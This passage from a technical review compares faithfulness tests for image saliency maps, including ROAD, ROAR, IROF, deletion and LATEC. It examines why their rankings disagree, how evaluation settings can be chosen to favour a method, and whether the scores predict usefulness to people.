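SmoothGrad's results on ROAD have varied between studies. Rong and colleagues found that it improved Integrated Gradients on the small images of CIFAR-10. But *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) compared eight methods on ImageNet photographs, and SmoothGrad came last with a ROAD score of 0.447, where lower is better. The next-worst method scored 0.292. Blurring the SmoothGrad maps improved the score to 0.185, the third-best of the eight.

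The effect of the blur may help explain why the tests' rankings differ, because IROF does something similar when it averages a map over segments. The tests also treat negative values differently.

| Test | Size of the unit, as a share of the photograph | Negative values | Result for SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 0.002% | kept | worse than random |
| ROAD on ImageNet | 0.002% | discarded | last of eight |
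| ROAD on ImageNet, blurred map | 0.002%, after blurring | discarded | third of eight |
| Single deletion | 6% | kept | far below Integrated Gradients alone |
| IROF | 0.3% | discarded | first to third of six |

SmoothGrad did well only where the tester both smoothed the map and discarded its negative values. Large units alone were not enough, since SmoothGrad did badly on the single-deletion test, which uses the largest units. Discarding the negative values alone was not enough either, as the unblurred ROAD result shows.

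Rong and colleagues' favourable result may fit the same pattern. Tomsett and colleagues point out that one pixel covers 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, about as much as a 9 × 9 square covers of an ImageNet photograph. A single pixel is therefore a fairly large unit on CIFAR-10.

Retraining is the most obvious difference between ROAR and the other tests, and it may contribute to the conflict. But SmoothGrad also failed in ROAD on ImageNet without any retraining, so retraining cannot be the only cause. The evidence is limited to a few results from different networks, and some apply SmoothGrad to the plain gradient while others apply it to Integrated Gradients.

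A controlled comparison would use one network, one set of photographs and one set of SmoothGrad maps, and vary three things: pixels or segments, signed or absolute values, and the original or a retrained network. Pixels and segments each need their own random removal order as a control, because removing solid patches does more damage than removing scattered pixels.

Four of the eight combinations need no training, and running them would answer the questions about units and signs within hours. The other four, plus two random controls, need 30 trainings even at a single removal level with five repetitions. At 29 hours each on eight GPUs, these would take 36 days. Training on CIFAR-10 would take much less compute, but its large pixels could hide the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

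Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad and VarGrad to five saliency methods and found no substantial gain in faithfulness, whereas VarGrad had brought large gains in ROAR. Their average for Integrated Gradients over ten faithfulness measures, which did not include ROAR, was 0.390 without either addition, 0.394 with SmoothGrad and 0.384 with VarGrad. Individual measures changed by as much as about 0.2, but some rose and others fell, so the average changed little.

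### Whether a test ranks methods the same way on every image

Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic behind the reliability figures for the mosaic tests, to check how far the rankings from different images agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If the images disagree half as much as random rankings would, alpha is 0.5. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

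The table gives alpha for the four saliency methods in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which used one network and all 10,000 test images. The last row is for a version of the Faithfulness Estimate that changes one pixel at a time.

| Test | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
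| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding the edge filter as a fifth "method" raised the highest value to 0.48, still well below 0.65, because the MoRF test ranked the filter low fairly consistently. The comparison excludes ROAR because it gives no score for a single image.

The average ranking can be stable even when alpha is low. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around the average scores were very narrow, so repeating the experiment on similar images would probably give the same order. But knowing that SHAP does best on average doesn't help much in judging whether its map is the best one for a particular image, which is what a doctor looking at one scan would want to know.

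A low alpha also does not prove that the test is at fault. The most faithful saliency method may actually differ from image to image, and Tomsett and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effects of the network, the saliency method and the test. They used only one small network and present their results as a warning, not as a general finding about these tests.

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same statistic and proposes changing how the network is trained to make the rankings more consistent. Any gain in consistency would apply to the modified network, so it would not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

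### Agreement across images and agreement across methods

Two studies seem to contradict each other on which tests agree. In one, Vandersmissen and Oramas took each saliency method separately and compared its scores on different tests, image by image. Deletion and ROAD scores were positively correlated, from 0.70 to 0.93. Insertion and deletion scores were negatively correlated, from −0.64 to −0.72, and the researchers conclude that these two tests reflect opposite ideas of a good map.

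Klein and colleagues compared how the tests rank saliency methods. They found that insertion and deletion correlated positively with each other, while ROAD correlated negatively with both.

The two findings are compatible because scores for a single image depend heavily on the image itself. Suppose a network's confidence in its prediction stays high for one photograph until most of the image has been removed, but drops almost immediately for another. The first photograph's map might have an insertion score of 0.8 and a deletion score of 0.3, and the second's 0.5 and 0.1. The first map looks better on insertion and worse on deletion, even if both maps are equally faithful.

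Tomsett and colleagues found that saliency maps for frog images tended to score better than maps for other classes under MoRF and worse under LeRF. Correlations between two tests' scores across images do not show whether the tests rank saliency methods the same way, unless testers subtract the score obtained by removing parts of the same image in random order.

Vandersmissen and Oramas report that the gradient-based methods did comparatively well on deletion. They write that these methods did well on ROAD too, but in their table SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have the two worst ROAD scores. For SmoothGrad, the two tests therefore gave opposite results, although their scores had a correlation of 0.70 across images. This weakens the paper's suggestion that testers might use a simple deletion test instead of the slower ROAD.

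LATEC, the benchmark of Klein and colleagues, is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 17 saliency methods and 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness, on nine datasets with three networks each. It tests 7,560 combinations of these, with 50 scores for each. For every saliency method, the researchers checked whether its ranks on the different measures varied less than random ranks would. On image data, the ranks of occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT did so in only about 27% of cases. KernelSHAP's ranks were consistent much more often, but mainly because it ranked near the bottom on nearly all of the faithfulness measures.

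The tests disagree partly because some remove patches and others remove pixels. Occlusion slides a patch over the photograph, so it does better on tests that remove patches. It ranked third of 17 on region perturbation and fifth on IROF, but 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping.

IROF and ROAD rankings agree only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 for the 11 methods outside the CAM and attention families. The rankings differ most for the attention methods. LRP Attention, which filters a transformer's attention weights by relevance, ranked first on ROAD but 16th on IROF, and attention rollout ranked second on ROAD but 15th on IROF. The attention methods run only on transformers, while the other methods' scores also cover two convolutional networks. This may explain part of the difference, because IROF scores vary between networks even for a random removal order.

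LATEC also shows a practical limit of IROF. On three-dimensional scans of adrenal glands, SLIC sometimes produced only two segments, the gland and the background. The only meaningful thing IROF can score then is which of the two to remove first.

### Maps that ought to fail

A test of faithfulness should give a poor score to a map that ignores the network. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues checked this in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* with three dummy maps: random values, a Sobel edge filter, and a smooth bright spot in the centre of every image. They ranked the dummies alongside nine real methods on 14 measures, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

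The measures did not include IROF, ROAD or ROAR. The most similar measure to IROF was Selectivity, which removes patches of 14 × 14 pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with the most relevant patch.

None of the six faithfulness measures consistently ranked all three dummies at the bottom. With ResNet-50, both Selectivity and pixel flipping ranked the random map well, probably because scattered black squares severely disrupt this network's predictions wherever they fall, as with the photographs it classified as crossword puzzles. Another measure, which checks whether the output rises steadily as the tester adds pixels in order of importance, ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

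Stassin and colleagues also repeated the faithfulness tests with four replacement values: black, white and two kinds of random value. They compared the resulting rankings of the 12 maps with Kendall's τ, which is the share of the 66 pairs of maps that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Selectivity was by far the most stable, with τ above 0.85 for every pair of replacement values, so at most about five pairs in the ranking changed order. For pixel flipping, τ sometimes fell below 0.2, meaning that more than 26 pairs changed order. Removing patches made the ranking much less dependent on the replacement colour. But Selectivity was one of the two measures that gave the random map a misleadingly good score, so its stability is not evidence that it measures faithfulness.

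### Noisy measures of one thing, or measures of different things

When the tests disagree, averaging their results should give an answer closer to the truth if they are noisy measurements of the same quantity. But if they measure different quantities, the average may not correspond to anything a user wants to know.

Shanklin and colleagues mostly take the second view. They write eight criteria, including AOPC, insertion and Faithfulness Correlation, in a common mathematical form and find that each tests a different claim about the model. In their account, researchers broadly agree that a faithful explanation makes a correct claim about the model's behaviour, but a heatmap comes without a statement of that claim. A bright patch on a dog's head could mean that the prediction would fail without the head, that the head alone would be enough, or that the output would fall in proportion to the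 brightness of whatever the tester removes. One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

The three-patch example from the ROAD section supports this view, since switching the removal order reversed the ranking there without any noise. But measurement error also plays a part. When Tomsett and colleagues ran the same MoRF test with two replacement values, the scores for individual images correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77, even though the claim under test was arguably the same both times. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the replacement value can be either part of the claim or a detail of the measurement, depending on the setting.

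Their argument is limited because the common form covers only criteria that compare a fixed model's scores for an original input and altered versions of it. Unsurprisingly, the eight criteria therefore share one standard of accuracy. ROAR falls outside the form because it changes the model. One could argue that ROAR uses a different idea of faithfulness, based on the information in the pixels rather than on how one particular network uses them.

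The paper's case study, on lending, shows how the purpose of an explanation can determine which criterion to use. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. The equal split is a defensible way to share out responsibility, but it is a poor guide for an applicant looking for a mistake in the file.

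With photographs, too, the right test depends on what the user wants to know, which is a reason for caution about LATEC's main summary. It averages a method's ranks over all the faithfulness measures. Klein and colleagues also report the spread of the ranks, which helps. But pixel flipping and deletion, which are nearly the same test, together have twice the weight of ROAD in the average. Choosing different measures could change a method's average rank even if its saliency maps stayed the same.

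### Choosing the settings that make a method win

Authors can also choose settings that make a particular method rank first. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, took a standard MoRF test and varied the number of pixels per step, the replacement value (two kinds of noise or a blur) and whether to normalise the maps. These options are all common in published work, and together they give 18 combinations. They then looked for the combination that most favoured each of three methods: LRP, the gradient and KernelSHAP.

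On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, replacing noise with blur moved LRP from last place to first. On PneumoniaMNIST, a dataset of small chest X-rays, each of the three methods could rank first. The table gives the PneumoniaMNIST scores, where lower is better.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
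| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. The area seems to grow with the number of steps, so removing more pixels at a time lowers every score even if the curve keeps its shape. This also inflates the large "improvements" the paper reports in a single method's score after a change of settings. KernelSHAP and the gradient win by only about 0.4 on 500 images, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these margins.

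The results were harder to manipulate on ImageNet. On a sample of 100 photographs, the gradient had the best score with the standard settings and with all three manipulated ones, although KernelSHAP came within half a point of it.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose two safeguards. The first is the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages each method's rank over every acceptable combination of settings. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. The standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so LRP and KernelSHAP are practically tied. The second safeguard is a public database of standardised results, which would save other researchers from repeating the computation.

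An averaged rank makes it much harder to benefit from one lucky setting, but someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and the paper warns that a poor choice could make manipulation easier. The rank also depends on which other methods are compared.

The ImageNet results show another weakness. The gradient has the worst average rank on ImageNet, although it ranked first under all four settings for which the paper prints scores. It must have ranked low under many of the other settings, so it is odd that a search for settings favourable to its rivals did not find them. The search compares raw scores, which change with the number of steps, so it may have missed settings in which a rival ranked first.

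Authors can influence a comparison without meaning to mislead. LATEC's researchers adjusted a measure's settings when its scores were too similar to separate the saliency methods. They finished before looking at any ranking, which is a sensible precaution, but the adjustment still favors settings that produce differences. Fixing the settings in advance and publishing the results for all of them would require little beyond the experiments many authors already run.

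Comparisons can also mislead when they change two things at once. Kavak and Wachinger examined several recent versions of Integrated Gradients that use image generators to produce both a new reference image and a curved path from it to the photograph. The researchers who proposed these versions credited the path for the better scores. When Kavak and Wachinger kept the generated reference but used a straight path, the maps scored as well or better.

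One of these methods, DiffIG, steered its paths with a reward trained on the same combined insertion and deletion score used to evaluate it. In its own results, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score without the steering. The steering therefore contributed little, and most of the gain came from averaging over many paths.

### Whether good scores predict usefulness to people

A map can do well on every removal test and still not help anyone. Automatic scores can also be far from human judgement, as the complexity measures in LATEC show. These measures are meant to assess whether a map is concise and understandable, but they treat each pixel separately. As a result, they ranked the scattered dots of LRP first and rated the compact blobs of Grad-CAM as more complex. Klein and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive and recommend either new measures or careful user studies.

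In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed participants a photograph and a classifier's prediction, and asked them to judge whether the prediction was right. Saliency maps helped participants no more than a few similar photographs from the training set did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, the classifier did better alone than with people who saw saliency maps. The maps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier did together.

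In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's output. Their 1,150 participants studied the network's decisions using the maps, then predicted its output for new images. Some methods helped people notice that a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, and learn how another network identified leaves. None helped with a set of ImageNet photographs on which the network often failed. Common faithfulness scores poorly predicted which methods would be useful.

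The faithfulness scores could still be correct despite both results. A map can correctly mark the dog's head as decisive without helping the viewer understand the decision, because it shows which part of the image the network relied on but not what it detected there.
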